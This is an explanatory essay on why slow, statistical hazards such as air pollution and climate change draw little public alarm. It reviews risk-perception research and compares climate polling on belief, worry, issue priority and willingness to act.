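# Why slow, statistical hazards fail to trigger public alarm

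## Hazards, risk judgments and what counts as alarm

Slow, statistical hazards harm people gradually and show up mainly in rates and probabilities across a population. They involve no single event and often no identifiable victim. Air pollution is one example, and climate change is the one researchers discuss most. Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied why people fear some hazards far more than their death tolls would suggest but barely worry about others that are far deadlier. Political scientists have also proposed explanations.

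Sudden and slow hazards can differ enormously in their death tolls. On March 28, 2025, a magnitude 7.7 earthquake killed at least 3,820 people in Myanmar. It was the year's deadliest disaster in *Earth, Wind & Fire* (2026), the annual count from EM-DAT, a disaster database at the University of Louvain in Belgium. EM-DAT recorded 16,607 deaths in 358 natural disasters in 2025, well below the 2005 to 2024 average of 57,429 a year. Air pollution contributed to an estimated 6.6 million deaths in 2021, according to the World Health Organization's news release *Global health gains face threat of reversal* (2026). That is about 18,000 deaths a day, more than EM-DAT recorded from natural disasters in all of 2025.

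Comparing deaths somewhat overstates the toll of air pollution relative to disasters, because older people and people with chronic illness are among those most at risk from bad air, while an earthquake can kill anyone in the building. Years of life are a fairer measure. The Health Effects Institute (2025), a research body with a higher estimate of air pollution deaths (7.9 million in 2023), also estimates that pollution led to the loss of 161 million healthy years of life that year through noncommunicable diseases such as heart disease. If each of the 57,429 people who die in an average disaster year lost seventy years, the total would be about 4 million. The pollution figure also includes years of illness, but the gap is far too wide to be explained by that difference.

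### Hazard, risk and four properties that come apart

A hazard is anything that can cause harm, such as a fault line, a pesticide or a busy road. Risk is how likely and how severe that harm is for the people exposed to it. A cylinder of chlorine in a locked store is a serious hazard but a very small risk to someone walking past. Governments did not always need to consider risk. *Understanding Hazards and Risks*, a chapter from the US National Academies Press, describes a time when officials asked only whether a danger was present, such as whether a food was "adulterated". Informed decisions are harder to make about the hazards that cause most concern today.

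Slow, delayed, diffuse and statistical hazards are different, though writers often use the terms interchangeably. A slow hazard does its damage over years. A delayed hazard causes harm some time after exposure. A diffuse hazard spreads its harm thinly over many people and places. People know a statistical hazard mainly through rates and probabilities across a population, rather than through identifiable events or victims.

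Air pollution has all four properties, and the last is the least obvious. WHO's *Health effects of air pollution* attributes close to 84% of the deaths to noncommunicable diseases, which also kill people who breathe clean air. Researchers estimate these deaths instead of counting them one by one. Our World in Data's *Deaths from air pollution* (2026) explains that they estimate how much pollution people breathe, then apply epidemiological models of how that exposure raises the risk of various diseases. Suppose that dirty air raises a hypothetical city's rate of fatal heart disease by a quarter, from 100 deaths to 125. The relative risk, RR, is 1.25, and the share of deaths due to pollution is (RR − 1) / RR, or 20%. Pollution therefore accounts for 25 of the 125 deaths, but doctors cannot identify which ones.

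Other hazards have only some of these properties. A heatwave kills within days, but its toll is largely statistical, because researchers estimate it by comparing the deaths in a hot week with the number they would normally expect. Reporting delays have kept many of the heat deaths of 2025 out of the total in EM-DAT, a disaster database. EM-DAT cites provisional reports of 16,469 preventable heat deaths in European cities that summer, almost as many as the 16,607 deaths it recorded for all disasters worldwide that year. Car crashes are diffuse, but each has a wreck and a named victim. A single release of radiation is sudden, while the cancers that follow it are delayed and statistical. COVID-19 was fast and terrifying, but its full toll is still a statistical estimate. WHO links the pandemic to 22.1 million excess deaths between 2020 and 2023, more than three times the officially reported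 number.

These distinctions matter because the explanations for weak alarm depend on different properties of a hazard. If delay keeps people calm, they should fear heatwaves but not radiation. If they stay calm because nobody can identify the victims, neither hazard should alarm them.

### Belief, worry, salience, priority and action

"People don't care about air pollution" could mean several things, and many disputes in this field come from shifting from one meaning to another. The table lists the meanings used from here on, each with an example of how a researcher might measure it.

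| Term | Meaning | A way to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | Thinking that a harm is real, likely or large | "How many people does air pollution kill each year?" |
| Worry | An unpleasant feeling about a possible future harm | "How worried are you about air pollution?" |
| Salience | How readily an issue comes to mind unprompted | "What is the most important problem facing the country?", with no list of answers |
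| Priority | The rank a person gives an issue when it competes with others for votes, money or effort | "Should the next billion go to cleaner air or to hospitals?" |
| Action | What people do, privately or politically | Records of purchases, votes and protests |
| Alarm | Worry strong enough, and salient enough, to produce demands for action | Worry, salience and demands, measured together |

Suppose a woman who lives beside a ring road agrees, when a pollster asks, that traffic fumes kill people, and says she is fairly worried about them. If the pollster had first asked her to name the country's biggest problem, she would have said rents. At the election she votes on rents, and she continues to drive. She holds the belief and feels some worry, but the issue has little salience for her, ranks low among her priorities, and does not lead her to act. Commentators could cite her poll answer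 as proof that the public is alarmed, or her vote as proof that it is indifferent. On the definition above, she is not alarmed, because her worry never turns into a demand.

People can also feel alarm about a risk they judge to be small. A nervous flyer can believe that the plane is safe and still grip the armrest for the whole flight. People can also reduce a risk without feeling alarm, as when a family buys a gas stove because it cooks faster than wood and so breathes less smoke. Weak alarm therefore does not prove that people are ignorant of a hazard or that nobody is dealing with it. The next section uses survey data to examine how many people believe climate change is happening, how much they worry about it and how salient it is to them.

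### Judging by analysis and by feeling

Psychologists commonly distinguish two ways of judging a risk. The first is analysis, which uses numbers and rules to work out how many people a hazard kills each year, how likely an accident is, or how many deaths to expect when that likelihood is multiplied by the accident's size. Analysis is slow and takes effort, and most people who learn it do so at school. The second way relies on feeling and association. The words "nuclear reactor" call up images and memories, and with them a quick sense of good or bad that psychologists call affect. People can judge the risk by that feeling before they do any analysis.

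This picture simplifies a family of theories, known as dual-process theories, whose supporters disagree among themselves. Some think the mind has two separate systems. Others see a single continuum, or doubt that speed, lack of effort and emotion go together as regularly as the two-way split implies. In practice people mix the two modes of thinking, as when someone reads a death rate, feels a jolt and looks for more figures. The distinction is still useful for describing inputs, since a statistic and a smell of smoke reach a person by different routes. The psychologist Elke Weber built on it when she argued that global warming gives people no felt signal of danger.

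Neither way of judging settles what a person will do, because hazards usually come with something that people want. Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, set out a simple model of this:

RT(X) = PB(X) − b × PR(X)

Here RT(X) is a person's readiness to take risky option X, PB is the benefit they perceive in it, PR is the risk they perceive in it, and b measures how much they mind risk in general. A commuter who drives every day may judge the danger of roads accurately but value the car enough to accept it. So a lack of protest about a hazard can reflect a large PB rather than a small PR.

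The model treats benefit and risk as separate inputs, but there is evidence that people do not. In *The taxonomy of risky activities and technologies*, Sokołowska-Pohorille and Rey (2025) asked 382 people to rate the benefits and risks of 24 activities and technologies. They found a very strong inverse relationship, with people seeing less risk in things they considered more beneficial. Useful things are quite often dangerous, so careful analysis would be unlikely to produce such a neat trade-off. A plausible explanation is that both ratings draw on one overall feeling about the activity, although a wish to give consistent answers could produce some of the same pattern.

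### The dread and unknown factors

The best-known attempt to find out which features of a hazard drive people's judgments began at Decision Research, an institute in Eugene, Oregon. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *How safe is safe enough?*, gave members of the Oregon League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, and their husbands a list of 30 activities and technologies, among them swimming, power mowers, pesticides, surgery and nuclear power. Participants who judged risk put the items in order, gave the least risky one a score of 10, and scored the others in proportion, so that a 20 meant twice as risky. All of the participants also rated every item on nine seven-point scales:

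- whether people take the risk voluntarily
- whether death or injury comes immediately or later
- how precisely the people exposed know the risk
- how precisely science knows it
- how far personal skill or care can avert the harm
- whether the risk is new or old
- whether it kills people one at a time or in large numbers at once
- whether people can think about it calmly or dread it at gut level
- how likely a mishap is to be fatal

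Averaging the answers gives a profile of nine numbers for each hazard. Many of the scales were correlated. Risks that people considered voluntary also tended to seem well known and controllable to them. Factor analysis, a statistical method for finding a few underlying dimensions that would reproduce such correlations, showed that two were enough. The researchers called one factor dread. It combines catastrophic potential, certain death and a gut feeling of dread, and later studies also linked it to lack of control and an unfair split of risks and benefits. The other factor, unknown risk, combines newness, delayed effects, involuntary exposure and poor understanding by science and by the people exposed.

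Bicycles score low on both factors. Handguns score high on dread and low on unknown, since everyone understands what they do, and food colouring is roughly the reverse. Nuclear power was the outlier, scoring at or near the bad extreme on every undesirable characteristic in *Rating the Risks*, a companion study from the same group. Radiation cannot explain these ratings, because X-rays also involve it, yet participants judged them more voluntary, more familiar, less dreaded and less likely to kill than nuclear power.

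The companion study also compared judged risk with the best available estimates of annual deaths, which existed for 25 of the 30 items. Experts' ratings followed these estimates so closely that, for them, "risk" seemed to mean annual fatalities. Lay people's ratings followed them only moderately. Four factors together predicted the ratings of the League members and a student group almost perfectly: dread, the likelihood that a mishap would be fatal, and the participants' own guesses about deaths in a normal year and in a disastrous one. Both groups ranked nuclear power as the riskiest item, while the third lay group, members of the Active Club, ranked it eighth.

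Almost 40% of respondents expected more than 10,000 deaths from nuclear power if the following year were a disastrous one, and more than a quarter expected at least 100,000. The official Reactor Safety Study had estimated that the worst credible accident would cause 3,300 prompt deaths, with odds of about 2,000,000 to 1 against it in the coming year. Prompt deaths exclude those from later cancers, so the public's guesses were less extreme than this comparison suggests. But they show that many people, unlike the experts, were rating a possible catastrophe rather than an average year.

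These results have held up reasonably well. Fox-Glassman and Weber repeated the 1978 study in 2013 with 83 people recruited online, eight of whom were dropped for not reading the instructions. The rank order of the hazards had barely changed, and the same two factors emerged, though dread carried more weight than before. Nuclear power averaged 64 on the risk scale and motor vehicles 50, although cars kill and injure many more people every year. Handguns scored highest at 77, while X-rays scored only 20. Sokołowska-Pohorille and Rey then changed the list to include nine contemporary concerns, such as global warming and fake news. They again found both factors in the averaged data, but only modest support for them in the data for individual people. Dread and unknown risk therefore describe how hazards differ on average, and may be a poor guide to how any one person thinks.

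All of this evidence is correlational, and asking how much people dread a hazard is similar to asking how risky it is. A strong link between the two answers therefore does not show that dread causes people to judge a hazard as risky.

Air pollution was not among the original 30 items, but the scales suggest how people would rate it. It kills people one at a time, and most people have learned to live with it, which points to low dread. Its effects are delayed, which would raise its score on the unknown factor, closer to that of nuclear power. Delay alone cannot explain why people stay calm, because participants rated the risks of nuclear power as delayed too, and two of the three lay groups still ranked it first for risk. The prospect of many deaths at once, which air pollution lacks, seems to matter more.

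The method also cannot measure salience, which bears directly on alarm. Every participant worked through a list of hazards supplied by the researchers, and the list itself brought each hazard to mind. A participant could give nuclear power a 64 and not think about it again for a year. Those who judged risk were also told to consider the risk of dying from each item. The responses therefore capture beliefs, some feeling, and a view of what is acceptable.

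## How alarmed the public is about climate change

Climate change is a good test of whether slow hazards cause little public alarm, because pollsters have asked about it for decades and across most of the world. The answers depend heavily on the question. Most people say they believe in climate change and worry about it, but few rank it first when they have to choose between issues, and few do anything about it that takes much money or effort.

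### Belief and worry

*Climate Change in the American Mind* (2026) is a recent round of a survey series by the Yale Program on Climate Change Communication and George Mason University that began in 2008. Of the 1,068 American adults surveyed in April 2026, 68% thought global warming was happening and 16% thought it was not, while 59% thought humans were mostly causing it. Two-thirds (66%) were at least somewhat worried, including 29% who were very worried.

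Outside the United States, belief also seems to be high. *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, a study covering 63 countries, reports an average belief rating of 85.7%, which varied very little between countries. This is a mean rating, not a share of people, so it isn't directly comparable to the American 68%. Support for climate policies averaged 72.2%. Agreement was lower when people had to do something in public, even something as small as posting a link. Willingness to share climate information on social media was 56.9%, and ranged from 17.6% in Latvia to 93.3% in Kenya.

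Gallup's American series on climate worry goes back to 1989. In *Climate Change Concern Near Its High Point in U.S*, Jones (2026) reported that 44% of adults worry "a great deal", close to the 2020 record of 46%. Another 22% worried "a fair amount", according to Global Government Forum's *Climate change concern among US citizens at near-record high* (2026). The total, 66%, matches the Yale and George Mason figure, although both figures combine very worried Democrats with mostly unworried Republicans.

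The two series give similar figures for how many people worry but different figures for how many worry a lot. In one, 44% worry "a great deal", while in the other, 29% are "very worried". The labels probably explain the difference. A moderately worried person who finds "very worried" too strong might still choose "a great deal" when the next option down is "a fair amount". There is therefore no exact figure for how many Americans are seriously worried, and people can cite a high or a low one depending on which they prefer.

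People also seldom talk about climate change. In the Yale and George Mason survey, 69% said they rarely or never discuss global warming with family and friends. Only 17% heard people they know mention it at least once a month, down from a peak of 25% a few years earlier.

### Salience and priority

Near-record worry has not made climate change a leading issue in American elections. Gallup telephoned 1,057 registered voters between October 1 and 19, 2026, shortly before the midterm elections. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) reports that the economy, healthcare and the war in Iran led voters' priorities. Climate change came last of 11 issues. *Gallup names top concerns of US voters ahead of elections*, a UA.News article relaying the results from The Hill, reports that 29% called climate change extremely important to their vote, compared with 50% each for the economy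 and healthcare, 47% for the war and about 40% for immigration.

Climate change's last place means less than it seems to, because a rank depends on which other issues are on the list. In Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026), environment and climate policy ranked 13th of 16 issues, and 41% of registered voters called it very important. Climate change also ranked low in earlier elections. Gallup's figure before the 2022 midterms was 26%, the lowest of seven issues, according to Money Talks News' *7 Big Issues for American Voters in 2022* (2022). Gallup's 2026 figure is three points higher, but that rise is within the 2026 survey's margin of error of about four points. In the 2024 presidential election, climate change was one of only two issues out of 22 that half or fewer of voters rated extremely or very important, according to Wolf's *The undeniable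 crisis that's not driving American voters* (2024).

Rating questions like these let voters call as many issues as they like very important. The average voter did so for about eight of the 16, based on the sum of the shares in Pew's table. The ratings show whether people have some concern about an issue when a pollster reminds them of it, but not what they would give up for it.

In other polls, respondents had to choose among issues. For Research!America's *In your opinion, which of the following are the most serious issues*, they picked the three most serious issues facing the country from a list. Likely voters in Rasmussen Reports' *Midterms 2026* (2026) had to pick one issue out of eight. For Pew Research Center's *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center* (2026), registered voters said in their own words which one issue they most wanted candidates to talk about. By contrast,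 Napolitan News (2026) reported how important voters think it is to fight climate change, without having them weigh it against other issues. The table shows these 2026 results beside the two ratings above.

| What respondents did | Source | Climate change | The economy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Said how important it is to fight climate change | Napolitan News | 47% "very important" | not part of the question |
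| Rated 16 issues | Pew Research Center | 41% "very important" | 84% |
| Rated 11 issues | UA.News, from Gallup | 29% "extremely important" | 50% |
| Picked three issues from a list | Research!America | 14.5% | 45.0% |
| Picked one issue out of eight | Rasmussen Reports | 2% | 48% |
| Named one issue unprompted | Pew Research Center | not among the main answers, the smallest of which drew 4% | 29% |

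The samples and dates differ, which could explain gaps of a few points but not the gap between 47% and 2%. Most of that gap arises because respondents had to choose a single issue. If every voter ranked climate change second, Rasmussen's question would give it 0%. A forced choice measures an issue's priority relative to others, which can fall while worry about the issue holds steady. This may have happened between 2024 and 2026, when the share picking climate change in Research!America's poll fell from 26.4% to 14.5%. Gallup found worry near its record in 2026. The size of the fall is uncertain, though, because the poll's list of options also seems to have changed, with "political conflict" drawing 27.2% in 2024 and 0.0% in 2026.

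The open question comes closest to measuring salience, but it too allows only one answer, and it is about what candidates should discuss. Someone who thinks about climate change every day but expects Congress to do nothing about it might well answer "prices".

Answers to questions about voting also depend on what the candidates offer. The Guardian's *Midterm voters are worried about climate, but their candidates are ignoring it* (2026) found the word "climate" on only two of the campaign websites of Senate candidates in eight battleground states. A poll by the Environmental Voter Project, an advocacy group, found that voters in those states who want politicians to talk more about the climate crisis outnumber those who want less by three to one. A national survey by the Yale Program on Climate Change Communication and George Mason University found a smaller gap, with 42% of registered voters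 wanting to hear more from candidates about reducing global warming and 23% wanting to hear less. Wanting to hear more does not make the issue a priority, however. In the same survey, 59% said that a congressional candidate's position on renewable energy would not decide their vote.

### What people say they would pay, and what they do

*Globally representative evidence on the actual and perceived support for climate action* (Andre et al., 2024) is the largest study of willingness to pay. It used four questions added to the Gallup World Poll of 2021 and 2022, which reached 129,902 people in 125 countries that together hold 92% of the world's population. Asked whether they would contribute 1% of their household income every month to fight global warming, 69% of people said yes, another 6% said they would give a smaller share, and 26% said they would give nothing. The share saying yes ranged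 from 30% to 93% across countries, and averaged 78% in the poorest fifth of countries and 62% in the richest fifth.

The researchers also asked people to guess how many out of 100 others in their country would be willing to pay the 1%. The average guess was 43, which is 26 points below the share who said yes, and the average was too low in all 125 countries. Andre and colleagues call this pluralistic ignorance, meaning that people systematically misjudge what others think. They argue that it holds back action, because people who expected more of their compatriots to contribute were more willing to contribute themselves. But the causation could run the other way if people base their guesses about others on their own views.

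The 26-point gap may also arise because people underestimate their neighbours' generosity or because they overestimate their own. University of Bath's *1% Giving* (2024), a sceptical blog post, raises the second possibility. The question makes overestimating easy, because nobody collects the money and respondents are not told who would receive it or what else it could buy. Andre and colleagues do have some evidence that people who say yes are more generous towards the cause. In an American sample, they gave 43% more to a climate charity when real money was at stake. This does not show that they would give 1% of their income every month, and if many of them would not, the 43% that people guessed may be a better forecast of behaviour than the 69% who said yes.

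American voters also report doing less about global warming than they say they would do. In a survey of 930 registered voters by the Yale Program on Climate Change Communication and George Mason University, 31% said they would contact government officials about global warming if asked, but 10% said they had done so in the past year. Similarly, 10% said they would "definitely" join a campaign to persuade elected officials to act, while 2% said they were taking part in one. Some of this gap may exist because many people who would act if asked have presumably never been asked. But the actions are also self-reported, and people may well exaggerate them.

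### How much worry would be enough

The claim that the public underreacts requires a standard for how much worry or effort is right.

Expert opinion is a standard for judging what the public believes about the cause of climate change, but it does not settle how much anyone should worry about it. Reviews of the research on scientific opinion, which the Yale Program on Climate Change Communication and George Mason University cite, find that between 90% and 100% of climate scientists are convinced that humans are warming the planet. Only 59% of Americans think that humans are mostly responsible. Scientists' agreement about the cause does not determine whether a government should spend its next billion on cleaner energy or on hospitals. Climate scientists have no special knowledge of hospitals, and climate science cannot determine how much weight to give people who are not yet born.

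Expected damage looks more objective. It is the harm in each possible outcome, D, multiplied by that outcome's probability, p, and added up:

Expected damage = p₁D₁ + p₂D₂ + … + pₙDₙ

Estimates of the total damage from climate change depend heavily on choices that no measurement can settle, such as how much to discount future losses. If climate change does $1 trillion of damage in exactly a century, that loss is worth about $370 billion today when discounted at 1% a year, but only about $7.6 billion at 5%. Small chances of an enormous catastrophe create a similar problem, because most of the total may then depend on probabilities that nobody knows well. Even if everyone agreed that the loss was worth $370 billion today, no formula would give the share of voters who ought to call it "extremely important". The size of a problem doesn't settle its priority either, since a smaller problem with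 a cheap remedy may deserve the money first.

A third option is to judge the public's response by people's own stated values, and by this standard it does look too small. Pew Research Center's *Americans Are Increasingly Pessimistic About Avoiding the Worst Effects of Climate Change* (2026) reports that a majority of Americans say the federal government is doing too little about climate change, and that about six in ten expect countries to do too little to avoid its worst effects. In the Yale and George Mason survey, 42% of registered voters said they should do more themselves.

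But stated values come from the same kind of survey questions as stated worry, which commit respondents to nothing, and the answers conflict with one another. In that survey 77% of voters supported regulating carbon dioxide as a pollutant, while 53% supported more offshore drilling for oil and gas and 78% were worried about the price of gasoline. It is not clear which of these answers should serve as the standard. People who feel strongly may also do nothing, because a person can want everyone to pay and still see no point in paying alone. Only 37% of voters were at least moderately confident that people like them, working together, could affect what the federal government does about global warming. The standard is also too lenient on people who do not care about a harm, because by that standard they can never underreact to it.

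### Which version of the claim survives

Most people believe in climate change, feel some worry about it and want something done. In the survey by Andre and colleagues, 89% of people said that their national government should do more. The claim that the public is not alarmed is much stronger if it is about priority and effort, because most American voters put other issues first and few put pressure on politicians.

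The number of alarmed people then depends on what counts as a demand for action. It could be large if agreeing with an interviewer that the government should do more is enough. If a call or letter to an official is required, it is at most about a tenth of American voters, and probably fewer, since some of that tenth may not be very worried or may not think of the issue unprompted. Even this version of the claim may not hold everywhere, because the evidence on ranking is almost entirely American and stated willingness to pay was higher in poorer and hotter countries.

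About two-thirds of Americans say they worry about climate change, so a theory that people are indifferent to it would not fit the evidence. Psychological explanations need to address the harder question of why that worry so rarely takes priority.

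## Risk as feelings and the missing signal of danger

Worry about climate change rarely takes priority. One explanation is that most of this worry is a considered opinion that involves little fear. Fear makes people drop other things and act, but a slow hazard seldom provokes it. This explanation relies on a theory that people's feelings about a risk can differ from their own estimate of it.

### Feelings that do not follow the estimate

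Most theories of choice under risk assume that people judge how likely and how bad each possible outcome would be, then pick the option with the best overall value. They treat any fear felt along the way as a by-product of this calculation. Some theories include emotions, but only as outcomes to predict. For example, someone deciding whether to sell a share might consider the regret they would feel if its price then doubled. *Risk as Feelings* (Loewenstein, Weber and colleagues, 2001) calls these anticipated emotions and contrasts them with anticipatory emotions, such as dread, which a person feels while deciding.

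The risk-as-feelings hypothesis gives anticipatory emotions a much larger role. Feelings can arise with almost no thought, as when a sudden bang frightens people before they know what made it. Feelings also influence behaviour directly, and people often follow them even when they think another course of action is best. People with phobias typically know that they have little to fear from a lift or a spider, but avoid it anyway. Loewenstein and colleagues accept that feelings and estimates of risk usually agree and affect each other. Their hypothesis concerns why the two sometimes differ, and how people act when that happens.

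Feelings about a risk can diverge from estimates of its likelihood and severity because the two respond to different things. Loewenstein and colleagues argue that several factors, including vividness, affect feelings but have little or no effect on those estimates. In one study, people would pay more for flight insurance against death from "terrorist acts" than against death from "all possible causes". The second policy also covers terrorism, so it is worth at least as much, but terrorism is easier to picture.

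Immediacy also affects how people feel about a risk. In Welch (1999), nine students agreed to tell a joke in front of their class the following week for $1, and 49 refused. When the time came, none of the 49 changed their minds, but six of the nine backed out, even though telling the joke was no more dangerous than it had been a week earlier.

Fear also depends on evolution and learning. Monkeys raised in cages did not fear snakes until they saw another monkey react to one with fear, and then they learned the fear almost at once. They did not learn to fear flowers after watching a tape of a monkey apparently reacting with fear to one. Loewenstein and colleagues infer that people may learn to fear some dangers quickly and others, such as cars and cigarettes, slowly or not at all.

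These inputs are hard to separate from estimates of probability. Events that are easy to picture also tend to seem more likely, so a vivid description may raise both the estimate and the fear. Some of the better evidence that feelings have a separate effect comes from insurance. People who have been through a flood or an earthquake, or know someone who has, are much more likely to buy cover. In research that Loewenstein and colleagues cite, this remained true after allowing for how likely people thought another disaster was.

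### Why the odds matter so little to fear

If fear comes from picturing an outcome, it should not depend much on the odds, because a burning house looks the same in the mind at 1 in 100 as at 1 in 1,000. Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001), in *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, argued that people are less sensitive to probability when an outcome stirs emotion. They asked participants for the most they would pay to avoid either losing $20 or getting a brief but painful electric shock. Loewenstein and colleagues report the results:

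| Outcome to avoid | Price at a 1% chance | Price at a 99% chance | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losing $20 | $1 | $18 | 18 times |
| A painful electric shock | $7 | $10 | 1.4 times |

The average loss from a 1% chance of losing $20 is 20 cents, and from a 99% chance it is $19.80. Participants therefore overpaid to avoid the 1% chance even when only money was at stake, but the price they would pay still rose steeply with the odds. Their price for avoiding the shock barely rose, and they would pay more than half as much to avoid a very unlikely shock as to avoid a near-certain one.

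A companion experiment used a pleasant outcome and did not replicate. Rottenstreich and Hsee asked 40 people to choose between a kiss from their favourite movie star and $50. When the prize was certain, 35% chose the kiss, but when there was only a 1% chance of getting it, 70% did. *Many Labs 2* (Klein and colleagues, 2018) repeated the experiment with 7,218 people. In that sample, 51% chose the kiss when it was certain and 47% when it was unlikely, a tiny difference in the opposite direction. *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, an entry in FORRT's online atlas of replications, lists no other attempt to repeat the research.

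This failure weakens the general claim that strong feelings of any kind make people ignore the odds. It has less bearing on fear, because Klein and colleagues did not test the electric shock, and the thought of kissing a film star may not have moved many of their participants. Older studies of fear agree with the shock prices. When volunteers waited for a shock of known strength and probability, their heart rate and sweating rose with the strength of the shock, but its probability made no difference unless it was zero.

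This implies that people should worry about even a small chance of a harm they can picture. If they cannot picture it, a rise in its probability may change their opinion without frightening them. Climate scientists who raise their stated confidence in a finding from 90% to 95% may therefore persuade more people without alarming them.

### The affect heuristic

Risk as feelings is easy to confuse with the affect heuristic, an idea that the psychologist Paul Slovic and his collaborators developed. *Risk Perception and Affect* (2006), for example, calls reliance on risk as feelings "the affect heuristic." *Affect Risk and Decision Making* explains that people use this shortcut because consulting an overall impression of something is easier than weighing its pros and cons. Someone who dislikes nuclear power will therefore tend to judge it both dangerous and not very useful.

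With the affect heuristic, people's feelings shape their estimate of a risk, so the two agree. Risk as feelings also covers cases where they disagree, such as a nervous flyer who believes the plane is safe. If people judge climate change by their lack of fear, they should conclude that the risk is small. If their feelings and estimates don't match, they could think the risk is large and still do very little about it. The second pattern is closer to what most Americans tell pollsters, although the first may describe some of those who are not worried.

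The main experimental test of the affect heuristic builds on the finding that people see less risk in things they consider more beneficial. Finucane and colleagues (2000) tested whether changing one judgment would change the other. Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022), in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, repeated their experiment with 1,552 people, half recruited through an American platform and half through a British one. Participants rated the risks and benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives from 1 to 10. They then read a description that made either the risk or the benefit of each technology seem high or low, and rated both again. One text said that natural gas cannot replace electricity for jobs such as lighting or running motors. If people judge by overall feeling, reading that gas is less useful should make it seem more dangerous.

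Three of the four predictions held. Participants who read that a technology was riskier rated it as less beneficial, those who read that it was safer rated it as more beneficial, and those who read that it was more beneficial rated it as less risky. But reading about low benefits, as in the natural gas text, did not change how risky participants thought a technology was. Efendic and colleagues point out that their experiment does not show that feelings produce the link between risk and benefit ratings. A reader could decide that a technology is good overall, and adjust both ratings to match, without feeling much.

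### Weber's argument about global warming

Elke Weber, one of the researchers who proposed risk as feelings, applied it to climate change. Weber (2006), in *Experience-Based and Description-Based Perceptions of Long-Term Risk*, set out to explain why the public seemed so much less concerned than climate scientists. Her argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Worry drives precaution. People whom a hazard does not alarm do not protect themselves from it.
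2. Worry comes mainly from personal experience of harm, and from features of a hazard that people associate with danger. Statistics from experts produce much less of it.
3. Global warming supplies neither. Few people have suffered serious and noticeable harm from it, and its delayed, abstract risks do not evoke frightening associations.
4. So global warming does not frighten people, and they do less about it than they should.

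Weber used the dread and unknown factors to support the third premise. People who imagine climate change as a gradual rise in temperature may think it is well understood and even controllable, since an American could move from Miami to Vancouver. She thought only rapid, catastrophic change was likely to provoke a visceral reaction.

The argument can be tested except for the "should" in its conclusion, which depends on how much action is enough, and there is no generally accepted standard for that.

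### Does worry cause precaution?

Much of the evidence for the first premise shows only that worry and precaution are correlated. Weber cites survey data in which countries that worry more about global warming are also more willing to pay extra for gasoline to limit the damage. Loewenstein and colleagues asked 115 students to imagine finding out that their taxi driver was drunk when the only alternative was a five-mile walk. Those who expected to worry more than the average student also thought they were more likely than that student to get out, with a correlation of 0.58. But a student who had already decided to walk might have claimed to be worried to justify it.

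Patients with damage to the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, played a card game that gives a better idea of what happens when fear is absent. Players drew from four decks. Two paid $100 a card but included occasional losses so large that anyone who kept drawing from them would lose money. The other two paid $50 a card and were safer. Healthy players who had learned the game began to sweat slightly just before drawing from a risky deck, but the patients did not. The patients understood the game and wanted to win, yet they returned to the risky decks sooner than healthy players did and often went bankrupt. Knowing the danger was apparently not enough to keep them away from it. Loewenstein and colleagues acknowledge, however, that another effect of the brain damage could explain the results.

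Experiments that create fear avoid this problem, but their results conflict. In a second version of the joke study, Welch showed some of the students two minutes of the horror film *The Shining* before they decided. Only two of about 30 (6%) agreed to tell the joke, compared with ten of about 30 (33%) who had not seen the clip. In a series of experiments with more than 1,900 participants, Alempaki and colleagues reminded people of good or bad experiences and found no systematic effect on how much risk they would take. Participants who felt better did take more risks, so general mood may matter even if fear in particular does not.

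In all of these experiments, people make choices about dangers to themselves, so the results are a weak guide to climate politics. Fear makes people avoid whatever frightens them, which may be the cost of acting rather than the hazard. Weber notes that the costs of acting on climate change provoke strong negative feelings because they are concrete and immediate, while the damage is abstract and distant. A voter who opposes a carbon tax because she dreads next month's fuel bill is acting on a feeling. This could help to explain why prices outrank climate change even among people who worry about both.

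Fear can also make people avoid thinking about a danger. Researchers have studied this since the 1950s through fear appeals, messages meant to change behaviour by frightening people. Leventhal and Watts (1966) showed visitors to a state fair one of three films about smoking and lung cancer, which differed in how frightening they were. Loewenstein and colleagues report that people who saw the most frightening film cut down their smoking more than the others did, but were less willing to have an X-ray.

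A common explanation for mixed results like these is efficacy, the belief that one can act and that acting will work. Smokers can cut down whenever they choose, but they may only learn from an X-ray that they are already ill. Frightened people who see no useful way to respond may try to reduce their fear instead of the danger, for example by avoiding the subject. Efficacy is low for climate change, since most American voters are not even moderately confident that people like them can affect federal policy on it. Avoidance might be one reason Americans seldom discuss global warming, though lack of interest would also explain it.

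Weber wrote that worry may be necessary but not sufficient for people to protect themselves or limit the damage. One of her reasons is what she calls the single action bias, in which people who are worried about a risk take one step against it, feel better and stop. In the early 1990s she found that farmers who were concerned about global warming tended to change how they farmed, change how they priced their crops, or lobby the government, but hardly ever did more than one of these. Similarly, in a later study, farmers who could store grain were less likely to irrigate (a correlation of −0.52) or sign up for crop insurance (−0.47).

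These correlations do not show that relief from worry made the farmers stop, because a sensible farmer with no feelings about the matter might behave the same way. A farmer who can store grain until prices recover needs insurance less, and one who has just paid for a grain store may have no money left for irrigation.

Worry is also probably not necessary for action, since people sometimes reduce a risk for unrelated reasons, such as convenience. Some of Weber's own proposals do not rely on fear either. She suggests asking people to consider the arguments for conservation before the arguments against it, because in experiments on whether to wait for a benefit, the side people considered first had an advantage. She also recommends better teaching of science and statistics. The first premise is therefore more plausible as a claim about what people do voluntarily, when no rule, price or habit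 determines their choice.

### Where worry comes from

The second premise is that experience and association produce more worry than statistics do. Weber's example of vaccination complicates it. Parents who look up the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough read that about 1 child in 14,000 has a seizure after it, and a growing number then refuse it. Doctors know the same figure but stay calm because they have vaccinated thousands of children without trouble. The example shows that statistics can frighten people when they describe something vivid happening to their own child. Researchers have studied this difference between parents and doctors more closely in experiments on decisions from description and from experience.

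A hazard's name can change how much people fear it. Weber cites research in which reports of "mad cow disease" caused more fear than reports that used scientific names such as bovine spongiform encephalitis. "Global warming" may be a more emotional label than "climate change", but she argues that it has no particularly scary associations either.

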